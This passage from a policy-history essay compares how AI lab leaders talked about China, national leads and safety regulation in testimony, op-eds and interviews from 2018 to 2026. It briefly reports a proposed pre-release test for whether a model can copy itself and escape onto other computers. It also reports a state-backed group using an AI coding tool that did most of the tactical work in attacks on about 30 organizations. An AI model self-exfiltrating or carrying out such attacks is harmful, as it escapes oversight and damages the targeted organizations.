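Hassabis was more guarded when CNBC asked him on 31 October, the day before the British summit, whether China should be involved in discussions about AI safety. He replied that AI was a global technology and that as much dialogue as possible was important, "at least on a scientific level". Asked whether DeepMind was open to working with China, he said only that "we have to talk to everyone at this stage". Both answers are in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*.

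That month he had also outlined a sequence of international bodies, according to the Guardian, as quoted in OODA Loop's *AI risk must be treated as seriously as climate crisis*. The first would write reports, like the UN's climate science panel. A shared research center for AI safety, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, would come later, followed perhaps "one day" by an equivalent of the IAEA to audit systems. OpenAI, by contrast, had started with coordination and inspection.

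Amodei's position on cooperating with China is less clear. He signed the extinction statement, but that alone is a poor reason to count him among those who wanted to cooperate, because the statement doesn't commit him to any position on China. He discussed China that August with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* lists it among the interview's topics, next to bioterrorism and cyberattacks. At the summit he spoke instead about Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company hoped would guide other developers, according to its *Policy Recap Q4 2023*.

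### China at Bletchley Park

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, along with the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) describes criticism of the invitation to China from within the governing party, including a letter in which the former prime minister Liz Truss urged Rishi Sunak to reconsider.

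On the first day of the Bletchley summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to work together to identify and reduce the risks. The labs were not parties to the declaration.

The labs did join a more practical statement the next day, on testing advanced models for safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists as participants ten companies, including all five labs above, along with ten countries and the European Union. China is not listed, so it took no part when the summit moved from principles to arrangements that involved the companies. The British government ran the meeting, so China's absence does not show what the labs would have preferred.

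Musk had the most to say about China that week. In a public conversation with Sunak, he called China's presence "essential" and said it would be good if the United States, Britain and China were aligned on safety (Smout, *Elon Musk and Rishi Sunak chat China, killer robots*, 2023). He also gave a competitive reason, that without Chinese commitments on safety "they would just jump into the lead and exceed us all" (The Irish Times, *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit*, 2023).

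Neither Smout's report for Reuters nor *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) quotes Altman on China, but two articles are weak evidence that he said nothing about it. A preview by UKTN (2023) had featured Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among the leading guests. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* reports that Meta sent Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister.

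### Research, rules and restraint

Applied to the year's main statements, the four questions give these answers:

| Statement | Rival | Is a lead an aim? | Cooperation with China | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan, May | None | No | Not mentioned | Possible yearly limit on capability growth |
| Extinction statement, May | None | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Altman in Beijing, June | None | No | Safety research and rules | No request reported |
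| Musk with Gallagher, July | None | No | Rules | No request reported |
| Hassabis, October | None | No | Dialogue, at least among scientists | No request reported |
| Musk with Sunak, November | China, if left out | Avoid being overtaken | Safety commitments | No request reported |

None of these statements meets the test for race rhetoric. Musk's remark to Sunak comes closest, since he named China as a rival that might take the lead. But he wanted to bring China into an agreement and did not ask for policies to keep America ahead.

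Sharing safety research is the easiest kind of cooperation to offer. A lab can publish a method and keep building, although its rivals may use the method to improve their products. Accepting rules is a bigger concession, because a regulator may block a release. Restraint means giving up progress the lab could have made, and it is the only one of the three that would directly slow a race.

Musk signed the pause letter in March. In July, he launched xAI's website the same day he spoke to Gallagher, and critics suspected he had wanted the pause so that he could catch up with OpenAI. Altman and his colleagues raised the idea of limiting capability growth in May, but he is not reported to have repeated it in Beijing, where he could have put it to Chinese developers.

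### Foreign audiences and cheap requests

Altman made his clearest appeal to China in front of a Chinese audience. OpenAI's plan of 22 May, written for a general audience, did not mention China. Neither did its 29 June summary of his tour, which described policymakers as open to "exploring a global framework" for powerful AI. Altman had spoken to Beijing by video rather than in person, which may explain the omission from the summary, but the pattern is consistent with him adjusting his message to his audience. Musk was the exception, since he defended China to one of its fiercest critics in Congress, though he also had a business there to protect.

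The speakers gave up little by making these requests. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and its proposed inspectorate would have dealt with systems that did not yet exist. Altman was less welcoming to rules that were close to taking effect than to an international authority that might never exist. In London in late May, he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it passed a proposed law holding companies accountable for how people use their systems, Bloomberg reported. He soon said the company had no plans to leave.

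American policy also made it safer to call for cooperation. The October 2022 chip controls were in force throughout, and Washington tightened them on 17 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, told Henshall that the United States had "declared something close to economic war on China" and that the summit did not mean the two countries were growing closer. He thought export controls might even make Beijing more interested in safety rules, if its leaders decided they could not keep up and wanted to slow the United States down.

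Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was more hopeful, pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 despite poor relations. By that reasoning, a lab leader could sincerely want both an agreement with China and a lead over it. According to ETCentric, The Wall Street Journal put China one to two years behind in generative AI in June 2023. Altman could therefore ask for Chinese help that year without having to say whether he would give up the lead to get it.

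## Testimony to Congress, 2018 to 2025

Testimony to Congress allows a fairer comparison than Altman's 2023 appearances in Washington and Beijing, because witnesses address the same institution year after year. If a lab's staff talked about beating authoritarian states in 2025 but not in 2018, the presence of American lawmakers can't fully explain the change. The comparison is still imperfect because committees have different jobs and elections change who runs them.

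### Clark for OpenAI, April 2018

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, testified to a House subcommittee on information technology on 18 April 2018, days after OpenAI published its charter. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), he made recommendations on ethical norms, the AI workforce and measuring AI progress, which he presented as ways to keep the United States "a globally competitive place to invent and apply AI".

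Clark wanted the government to pay for more doctoral students. The University of California, Berkeley, received 474 applications for doctorates in AI in 2011 and 2,229 in 2018, but the number of places grew only from 13 to 46. Clark warned that without more investment in basic research, the country might squander its chance to lead, and so to shape "both national and global regulations and norms". He specifically asked Congress to fund students from abroad.

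Clark said that American leadership on norms, education and measurement would help "the entire world benefit from this technology". He did not mention China, although Zuckerberg had done so in the Senate earlier that month. He also enclosed the full charter, so the document Congress received contained both OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and its advice on staying competitive.

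Clark did not ask for licenses or limits on the speed of development. He hoped that if researchers agreed on norms early, Congress would not have to pass "reactive regulation" later. He also doubted that stricter measures would work, because "traditional control regimes" did not seem to apply to software that spread easily, ran on "standard compute hardware" and had developers all over the world. Anthropic, which Clark later helped to found, took a very different view of hardware in its 2025 testimony.

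### Altman's licensing agency, May 2023

Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, at a hearing called "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses. He also proposed safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release, such as one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would check whether the model met the standards.

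Altman did not want the licenses to burden small companies, academic researchers or open-source projects. He said the easiest way to exempt them would be to license only models that used more than a certain amount of compute, but he preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as helping someone create a new biological agent. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of the day didn't need a licensing agency, and that he was proposing one for the approach to AGI. The agency would have restricted OpenAI little at first, like the inspectorate the company proposed six days later. But it would have given the government power to stop OpenAI from building or releasing its most important future products.

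Altman opposed a fixed-length pause. When Senator Josh Hawley asked about the six-month pause proposed in the March open letter, Altman replied that he didn't know what developers would do when the six months ended. (The rush transcript prints this answer under Hawley's name.) He thought OpenAI might one day find something it didn't understand and have to stop, but saw no reason to stop yet. He preferred audits and safety standards to a "calendar clock pause".

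Senator Dick Durbin asked how an American agency could deal with AI built in other countries. Altman said the United States should act first, but that "to be effective we do need something global", and he cited the IAEA as a precedent. He thought this was more practical than it sounded. Few companies make competitive chips, he argued, so the United States could use its influence over the supply to set standards that other countries would have to work with to build advanced models. Senator Lindsey Graham objected that no such arrangement would work unless it dealt with China. Altman answered that the arrangement didn't have to be a world organization, as long as its controls had "global effect".

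Altman himself named China once, when Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency. His first answer was that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He also said he wanted America to lead, and in his opening remarks he had called US leadership "critical" because powerful AI should be developed with democratic values in mind.

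Together these remarks nearly meet the rule for dating a turn to race rhetoric. They fall short on a strict reading, because Altman was describing a side effect to avoid while still asking for the agency, and he did not present a lead over China as the goal. Even so, 25 days before he asked researchers in Beijing for help, he was already worried about China getting ahead. His views are unlikely to have changed in that time, so the audience probably explains the difference in what he said.

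### Amodei on the chip supply chain, July 2023

Amodei testified to the same subcommittee ten weeks later, on 25 July. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) did not name China either, but it emphasized the national lead much more than Altman's testimony had. His first recommendation was that the United States "must secure the AI supply chain, in order to maintain its lead", while keeping the technology away from bad actors. He meant the machines that make chips, the chips themselves, and the trained models that thieves could copy from the servers of companies like his own.

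His account of AI progress suggests why he started with chips. He told the senators that the power of an AI system depends roughly on the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by their speed and by the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two to five times a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming twice as efficient every year. Multiplied together, those rates increase the power of AI systems about six to twenty times a year. Two of the three factors depend on chips, so a country that can neither buy nor make good ones would quickly fall behind.

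Amodei's second recommendation was stricter than anything in Clark's testimony. He proposed that Congress require all new models to pass safety tests before release, with further checks during training. He thought there was "a real possibility" that this would slow AI development substantially, and that a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped companies would instead compete to be the first to meet the standards. His third recommendation was to fund research on testing, and he suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods, should oversee the process.

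He then said that controlling the supply chain would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies" without losing its lead. America would be in the position of lab A in the earlier example when no rival is close behind. The argument depends on the government using some of its lead for safety. If Congress adopts the chip controls but not the tests, the country will have a longer lead but no more safety testing than before.

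Amodei described cooperation between labs, which could tell each other about risks and ways to reduce them. Unlike Altman, he did not propose an international body. Both men testified to the same subcommittee in the same year, so this difference probably reflects their priorities more than their audience.

Amodei also told the senators that giving up AI in the United States would hand its power to "adversaries who do not share our values". His testimony fails to meet the dating rule only because he did not name the adversaries. The distinction is small, since Washington's main controls on advanced chips were aimed at China. He was already arguing for a national lead fifteen months before he published "Machines of Loving Grace", so his position changed less than his essays alone would suggest.

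### Altman returns, May 2025

Altman next testified on 8 May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". His written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), called for "concrete steps" to ensure that an American-led AI with democratic values "prevails over an authoritarian one". This statement meets the dating rule, but was not his first to do so. He did not name China in the written statement or his opening remarks.

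Altman mostly asked for more chips, data centers and energy. He promoted Stargate, a \$500 billion plan for American data centers that OpenAI had announced with partners and President Trump in January. He mentioned safety briefly, as something OpenAI already handled by testing its models and being open about the results. He did not repeat his requests for licenses, required tests or global standards. The international cooperation he now described was a program in which OpenAI would help other countries build data centers and they would invest in Stargate, which he said would support "continued US-led AI leadership".

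The senators also asked Altman about regulation. According to the summary in Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), he said it would be "disastrous" for the industry if the law required developers to vet their systems before release. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, describes the idea Altman rejected as government approval before release. Government approval would be more intrusive than vetting by developers, but Altman had asked for both in 2023, when he proposed requiring models to pass set tests and developers to hold a license.

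His reasons had changed too. In 2023 he argued for the agency by pointing to the danger of AI, telling senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". In 2025 he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", as Lima-Strong quotes him, and Fortune (2025) reported that he stressed not slowing America's AI efforts with ill-considered rules. He had raised the same concern with Welch in 2023, but as a risk to keep in mind when designing an agency. By 2025 it had become his test of whether a rule was acceptable at all.

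Even if Altman had only ever wanted licenses for systems approaching AGI, as he might argue in his defense, his own forecast should have strengthened the case for them. In his 2025 statement, he recalled that Brockman had told Congress in 2016 that AGI was probably between 10 and 100 years away, and said OpenAI was now "confident" of reaching it during Trump's time in office.

The new audience is part of the explanation. Fortune described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential, and thezvi quotes a guess that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. But one exchange suggests that he did not have to go so far to fit in. Senator Maria Cantwell asked all four witnesses whether the industry needed NIST to support standards. Microsoft's president and the heads of the chip designer AMD and the data-center company CoreWeave said yes. Altman said, "I don't think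 we need it. It can be helpful", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, had called standards a "code word for regulation". Three executives still supported standards in front of him. AMD and CoreWeave had less to lose than OpenAI from rules about testing models, so commercial interest may explain Altman's answer better than the setting does. IAPP also reported that Altman suggested the industry could work out the right standards and guardrails on its own.

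### Anthropic's testimony in 2025

Clark testified for Anthropic in 2025 before the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security, followed on 2 December at a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee hearing called "Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership". Congress chose China as the subject both times, so how often the witnesses mentioned the country means little, and the policies Anthropic asked for are better evidence.

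In *Statement for the Record*, Chhabra (2025) wanted the United States and its allies to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. He wrote that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best domestic ones, and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. China already had the advantage in electricity and manufacturing, and a large supply of AI researchers, so American policy could hold it back mainly through chips.

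Chhabra asked Congress to maintain strict controls on chips and to get allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. He also wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting computing power or using American models over the internet. In September 2025 Anthropic had barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using Claude, wherever they were based. Chhabra said this put national security ahead of near-term profit, and he asked Congress to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry. Such a law would also stop competitors from taking the customers Anthropic had turned away.

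Chhabra also had new evidence of a threat. That September, Anthropic had detected what it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's coding tool to attack about 30 organizations. The AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. This discovery gave the company a reason to talk more about China, regardless of what the committee wanted to hear.

Chhabra's testimony differs most from Amodei's in the purpose of the lead. Amodei wanted it partly to give the country time for strict safety rules, while Chhabra wanted it for military and economic strength and the spread of democratic values, and did not mention gaining time for safety. He proposed only *voluntary* standards, under which allied countries would urge developers to test models before release and publish the results. He thought one benefit would be that allied markets came to prefer American models.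 The subcommittee he addressed deals with foreign policy, so he may have left domestic safety laws for other hearings. His statement is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic emphasized on China than of the company having given up on required tests.

Chhabra wanted cooperation with allies and proposed no safety agreement with Beijing. He described the contest as one "between systems of government, not peoples", but also wrote that the Chinese Communist Party does not seek coexistence with the United States.

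### Constants and changes across the hearings

| Witness | Main request | China | Safety rules and speed | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, OpenAI, April 2018 | Norms, training, measurement | Not mentioned | Voluntary norms; nothing on pace | Global norms, with US leadership |
| Altman, OpenAI, May 2023 | A licensing agency | Named once, as a country that might move faster | Licenses, required tests, audits; no fixed pause | Standards with global effect |
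| Amodei, Anthropic, July 2023 | A secure supply chain and required tests | Not named; "adversaries" | Required tests; a slowdown may be necessary | Between labs |
| Altman, OpenAI, May 2025 | Infrastructure | Not named in his statement; "authoritarian" AI | Company practice; rules must not slow the US | Countries that invest in American AI |
| Chhabra, Anthropic, December 2025 | Tighter controls on chips and equipment | The rival throughout, with dozens of mentions | Voluntary standards; the largest possible lead | Allies |

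All of these witnesses treated American leadership as good, including Clark in the month of the charter. Praise for it in 2025 was therefore not new, but the reasons for wanting it had changed. Clark saw it as a way to shape the world's norms. In 2023, Altman hoped to use it to set global standards, and Amodei hoped it would make room for safety rules. By 2025, the aim in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements was to prevail over an authoritarian rival.

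Altman and Chhabra also drew different conclusions from American influence over the chip supply. In 2023 Altman thought this influence could help bring other countries into a common system, while Chhabra wanted to use it to keep China behind. The two aims can be compatible, since a government may restrict chips now and offer them later in exchange for an agreement, but Chhabra did not propose such an exchange.

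Positions on safety rules changed less steadily. Clark asked for norms instead of binding law in 2018, OpenAI called for strict regulation in 2023, and the 2025 witnesses again relied on companies to act voluntarily. OpenAI made its demand only after ChatGPT had made AI a political issue, and dropped it within two years. The demand was therefore not an original position that OpenAI abandoned under pressure from China.

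### How Congress shaped the language

In 2023, senators were talking about a race before the lab leaders did. At Altman's first hearing, Cory Booker dismissed the idea of a pause, saying, "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race." Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, warned that adversaries were moving ahead, and Chris Coons worried that Chinese developers were building the Communist Party's values into their models. When Peter Welch said he would trust an American agency more than international discussions, Altman replied that he believed "there's a way to do both" (Hendrix).

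In 2025 Altman went along with the senators more readily. Cruz opened by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and attacked European regulation at length. Cantwell, the senior Democrat, said she was "all for winning". Altman then put aside his prepared remarks, said that Cruz had inspired him, and told a story about growing up with computers in St. Louis. "I do not want to live in Europe either," he added, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

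Spoken remarks like these are weak evidence of what witnesses believe, because a witness can adjust them to what the last senator said. Written statements are somewhat better evidence, though witnesses know the hearing's title and can tailor their statements to it. Altman had written that American-led AI must prevail over an authoritarian version before he heard Cruz speak.

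## Sam Altman's July 2024 op-ed and similar statements from Meta and Google

In a Washington Post op-ed on 25 July 2024, "Who will control the future of AI?", Altman argued that American-led AI had to prevail over an authoritarian version. He repeated the argument to the Senate in May 2025. The op-ed is better evidence of his priorities than the testimony, because no committee chose the question for him. He was still lobbying, though, and used the op-ed to ask for four things.

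### Two futures and no third option

Altman described two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies build a global AI, spread its benefits and give others access to it. In the other, authoritarian governments or movements use AI to "cement and expand their power". Jason Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, quotes him as writing that "there is no third option". Altman thought America was ahead but could lose its lead, because authoritarian governments would spend enormous amounts to overtake it.

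To show what these governments want, he cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner in AI would "become the ruler of the world" and China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Both date from 2017, before OpenAI wrote its charter and before Altman spoke to the Beijing conference, so they can't explain why he was making this argument in 2024.

According to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, Altman warned that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would force companies to hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens and build "next-generation cyberweapons" to use against other countries. He said they would also keep a tight hold on AI's medical and scientific benefits.

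These fears are reasonable, but there are other possibilities. Perhaps neither side will get a lasting lead. Governments might build the most powerful systems together, as Altman and two colleagues suggested in May 2023. Or a few companies inside a democracy could end up with the power, which was the danger Altman emphasized in OpenAI's 2026 principles. If the two futures he describes in the op-ed were the only ones, anyone afraid of authoritarian AI would have to support the American companies, including his.

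Altman could reply that somebody will be ahead when AI becomes powerful enough to matter, and that it should be a democracy. That is a good reason to want a lead, but it doesn't establish how large the lead should be or how much safety to give up for it. America did not look close to losing its lead in 2024, at least by spending. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says the US has to do 4 things* (2024) cited Stanford figures for AI investment in the previous year of over \$67 billion in America and close to \$8 billion in China.

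### Security, infrastructure, commercial diplomacy and norms

Altman's first proposal was for companies and the government to develop better defenses for data centers, to stop hackers from stealing training data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Business Insider quotes him as saying this would ensure "our coalition maintains the lead in current and future models".

Altman asked for many more data centers and power plants, which he compared to the fiber-optic and coaxial cables that had kept America at the center of the digital revolution for decades. He also asked for investment in training engineers and researchers.

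Altman used "commercial diplomacy" to mean clear rules on export controls and foreign investment. Other countries were building their own data centers, and he wanted the U.S. government to decide which American chips, code and training data could go into them. He thought some of these might have to stay in the United States.

His request on global norms was the vaguest. He had been proposing the IAEA as a model since 2023, but now he mentioned it as only one possibility. Another was an investment fund that would pool money from countries committed to safe AI. He also suggested a body like the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names. Unlike the IAEA, ICANN does not inspect dangerous technology, so a lab would have much less to fear from an AI version of it.

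Altman sounded more impatient when he spoke to Axios the day before the op-ed appeared. He was grateful for what the White House and Congress were doing, but did not see "the level of seriousness that this warrants". He wanted state governments to do more about data centers, power, water and manufacturing. "We need the democratic — small 'd' democratic — world to win here," he said. He promised OpenAI would work with whoever won that November's presidential election.

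### What remained of the 2023 position

The four questions show how far he had moved since his address in Beijing:

| | Beijing, June 2023 | Op-ed, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | None | Authoritarian governments, with China and Russia as examples |
| **Is a lead an aim?** | No | Yes, for the United States and its allies |
| **Cooperation with China** | Safety research and rules | Work on catastrophic risk, while withholding technology |
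| **Speed** | No request reported | Faster construction of data centers and power plants |

Pablo Chavez, a former head of public policy at Google Cloud, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that Altman wanted to withhold technology from China but also called for engaging with the country to reduce catastrophic risks. Chavez took Altman's reasoning to be that China is too large and influential to leave out. In Beijing, Altman had instead cited the talent of Chinese researchers as a reason to include China.

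Part of the contrast comes from the audience. Altman had told the Senate in May 2023 that he wanted America to lead, and nobody would expect him to say so in Beijing. But he was much less sure of himself eleven weeks before the op-ed, when he addressed a Washington audience in a webinar at the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

In Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024), an interviewer asked Altman how Washington's strategic interest in chips affected OpenAI. Altman said the company was "clearly on the side of the US and our allies" and also wanted AI to benefit everyone, including people who live under governments it disagrees with. He said OpenAI debated the balance "all the time" and did not have an answer. He would have to decide, for example, where to build data centers and where to block access to OpenAI's services.

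Asked about building data centers abroad, Altman said he would like a "US led coalition, but a fairly broadly inclusive one", stressing that this was his personal view and that he was no expert. He could imagine countries agreeing on "rules of the club" for the most catastrophic harms, as they have for nuclear material. Both ideas reappear in the op-ed, but without the caveats. This may be a difference in presentation, since a newspaper column leaves less room for caveats than an interview. The audiences were similar, however, so a difference in audience explains this change less easily than it explains the contrast with Beijing.

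### Critics of the op-ed

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to require safety measures, objected the same day. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), the group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls but called the safety part of the plan "vaporware". He said Altman was asking for investments that would help his business, then making vague suggestions about an international organization in the distant future.

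Green-Lowe was right about the missing regulation. Altman did not repeat his 2023 request to the Senate for licenses and required tests, and none of the four requests in his op-ed would have replaced them. The export rules he wanted would govern where American technology went, and the security measures would protect it from theft. Neither would stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model at home.

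Others also saw a commercial motive. In GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group said Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion", one so important to American power that the government should subsidize it. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, found it ironic that Altman was worried about hackers stealing training data from OpenAI but not about OpenAI taking it from the people who created it.

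Grace Werner (2024) made a broader criticism in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, published in Palladium Magazine on 23 August. She argued that over two years the labs and their investors had gradually shifted from talking about cooperative progress for humanity to talking about a contest between nations. In her view, they did this to get the regulation they wanted and avoid the rest, and because fear of China was almost the only thing that could win bipartisan support for large public investments.

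Werner worried most that Chinese leaders were listening too. If they believed that the country that came second in AI would be permanently subordinate to the winner, they could spend heavily to catch up or try to stop American progress, perhaps by disrupting the production of advanced chips or even by seizing Taiwan. Americans would take either response as proof that they had been right to be afraid, and would speed up as well.

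Her mechanism is plausible, but most of her evidence concerns government policy. She describes American tariffs and chip controls, Chinese restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, and a \$47.5 billion Chinese chip fund. China announced the fund in May 2024, two months before Altman's op-ed, so the op-ed did not cause it. Chinese officials who could no longer buy the best American chips had a reason to invest in their own, regardless of what American executives said. The weaker claim that speeches helped build support for the controls is easier to believe.

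Her account of the timing also has little support, because the op-ed is the only lab statement she quotes. In quoting it, she replaces Altman's "they," which referred to authoritarian regimes in general, with "[the Chinese]." But she also says that Altman's and Amodei's early writings show a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all contest. If so, the labs changed their public emphasis more than their beliefs.

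Werner thought AI was too powerful for the United States to let rivals get ahead. She thought alarm about China might be justified if China were fully committed while the United States lagged, but she estimated that China was about a year behind. She proposed giving other countries access to frontier models running on secure hardware, so that they would have less to fear from falling behind.

### Zuckerberg's case for open models

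Two days before Altman's op-ed, Zuckerberg made his own argument about China in an essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Meta lets anyone download the weights of its Llama models, and one objection was that this gives them to China. In the passage that Chavez quotes, Zuckerberg replies that closing American models to keep them from China "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies".

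Chavez reads Zuckerberg as assuming that Chinese spies are already inside American companies' systems, so secrecy would do little to slow China down and would keep American developers from building on one another's work. Zuckerberg calls "decentralized and open innovation" America's advantage. He wants leading companies to work closely with the government and its allies to achieve a "sustainable first-mover advantage".

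Within three days, the heads of two competing companies had both argued for an American lead over China but drawn opposite conclusions about what to do with their models. Chavez points out that each conclusion suited its author's business. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it needs to protect them. Meta mostly uses AI in its own products and doesn't want to depend on a supplier such as OpenAI. Zuckerberg also worried about a few companies controlling closed models, a danger absent from Altman's two futures.

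Neither Altman nor Zuckerberg discussed China's own open models. A year later, Altman gave those models as his reason for releasing two open models from OpenAI. According to R&D World, he told reporters in August 2025 that without the release, most of the world would have ended up relying on Chinese open models. He also said his instinct was that export controls "don't work". He had moved toward Zuckerberg's position on openness and away from his own emphasis on withholding technology, but he still cited competition with China to justify his position.

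Meta became more explicit about national security. In November 2024 it promoted the use of Llama by American defense agencies and contractors, and Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, wrote that the company owed its success partly to America's "democratic values", as Fortune (2024) reported. Zuckerberg was still making the national security argument in August 2026. In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he warns that slowing American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead, which implies that almost any safety test that delays a release threatens the country.

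### Google's post and Hassabis's two positions

On 4 February 2025 Google revised its AI principles and dropped its 2018 promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, signed the accompanying blog post (Fortune, 2025). In Google's *Responsible AI*, they describe a "global competition" for AI leadership and write that "democracies should lead in AI development". They want companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that "supports national security".

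OpenAI (2024) had already used similar language the previous October, when it responded to a White House memorandum on AI and national security by writing that "democracies should continue to take the lead in AI development". Both companies followed this with a list of values that should guide the lead, and the lists differ only in that OpenAI has "fairness" where Google has "equality". By early 2025 the call for democracies to lead was close to a stock phrase in the industry, so Hassabis's signature under it is weak evidence of what he thought.

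In an interview at the Paris AI summit the following week, Hassabis defended the change. "Western democratic values are under threat," he says in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), adding that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was especially capable. He gave defense against cyberattacks and biological attacks as examples, and said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons. He also argued that powerful models, including Chinese ones, were now so widely available that the old policy made less sense.

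Yet in the same interview he treated a race between countries as a danger. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports his view that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He said rules had to be international because "otherwise you'll get nations competing". Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) adds his concern that countries trying to deny others a technological edge could make choices that harm humanity. These views are in tension with a statement he had signed a few days earlier, which said that democracies should lead.

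Someone can consistently want democracies to build the most capable systems and every country to follow the same safety rules. But the more democracies try to stay ahead, the less reason their rivals have to trust rules they helped write. Hassabis did not explain how to avoid this problem. He told Axios that cooperation would need governments, companies, academics and civil society, but he had no specific plan for bringing it about.

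Hassabis repeated both views in an April interview with TIME. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised not to use its technology for military purposes. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Billy Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis whether, given that promise, he had compromised. Hassabis said no, arguing that the world had become more dangerous and that "we can't take for granted anymore democratic values are going to win out". He called Google's work on cyber defense and biosecurity important for the West. When Perrigo asked what kept him up at night, he named international standards and cooperation among countries, companies and researchers in the final steps toward AGI.

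He was speaking to one journalist and one readership, so a change of audience can't explain the combination. The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025) reports that in June he told a festival in London that "there has to be some sort of international cooperation" for any regulation to be meaningful, though he thought this looked difficult in the current geopolitical climate. In 2023 he had outlined a sequence of international bodies that might end in an IAEA for AI. By 2025 he was less hopeful about cooperation but hadn't given up on it.

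### Dating each leader's turn

Altman's turn to race rhetoric dates from his op-ed of 25 July 2024, or from the day before if the Axios interview counts. In the op-ed, he names authoritarian governments as the rival, gives China as an example and makes keeping the lead a goal. GZERO Media said at the time that his argument was not new, so he may have made it publicly in some form before. Even so, in May he had been unsure how to balance taking America's side with benefiting everyone, and by July he was telling readers they had to choose between two futures.

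Zuckerberg's essay of 23 July 2024 meets the rule because he names China and wants a lasting advantage over it. His position had changed little, since he had already warned the Senate in 2018 about falling behind Chinese competitors. The essay mostly adds a reason for Meta to keep publishing its models.

The rule gives no date for Hassabis. He came closest on 4 February 2025, when he signed a post saying that democracies should lead, but it names neither China nor authoritarian states. Altman also held both positions, wanting to beat authoritarian governments and still talk to China about catastrophic risks. But their emphasis differed, with Altman telling Axios that the democratic world had to win and Hassabis telling it that a race would make AI harder to keep safe.

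## Dario Amodei's case for a democratic lead, and the objections to it

Amodei has argued for staying ahead of China at greater length than any other lab leader. He made the case in four essays between October 2024 and June 2026, and Anthropic also published a policy paper on it. The reasoning in these documents is detailed enough for critics to challenge it step by step.

Amodei turned to race rhetoric in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". In it, he named authoritarian governments as the rivals, which he had not done in his 2023 Senate testimony, and said democracies should seek "a clear advantage".

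### From an entente to a coalition with rules

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects AI to greatly improve health and reduce poverty. He sees no similar reason for it to favor democracy or peace, since it also makes propaganda and surveillance easier. His "current guess" at an answer is an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment.

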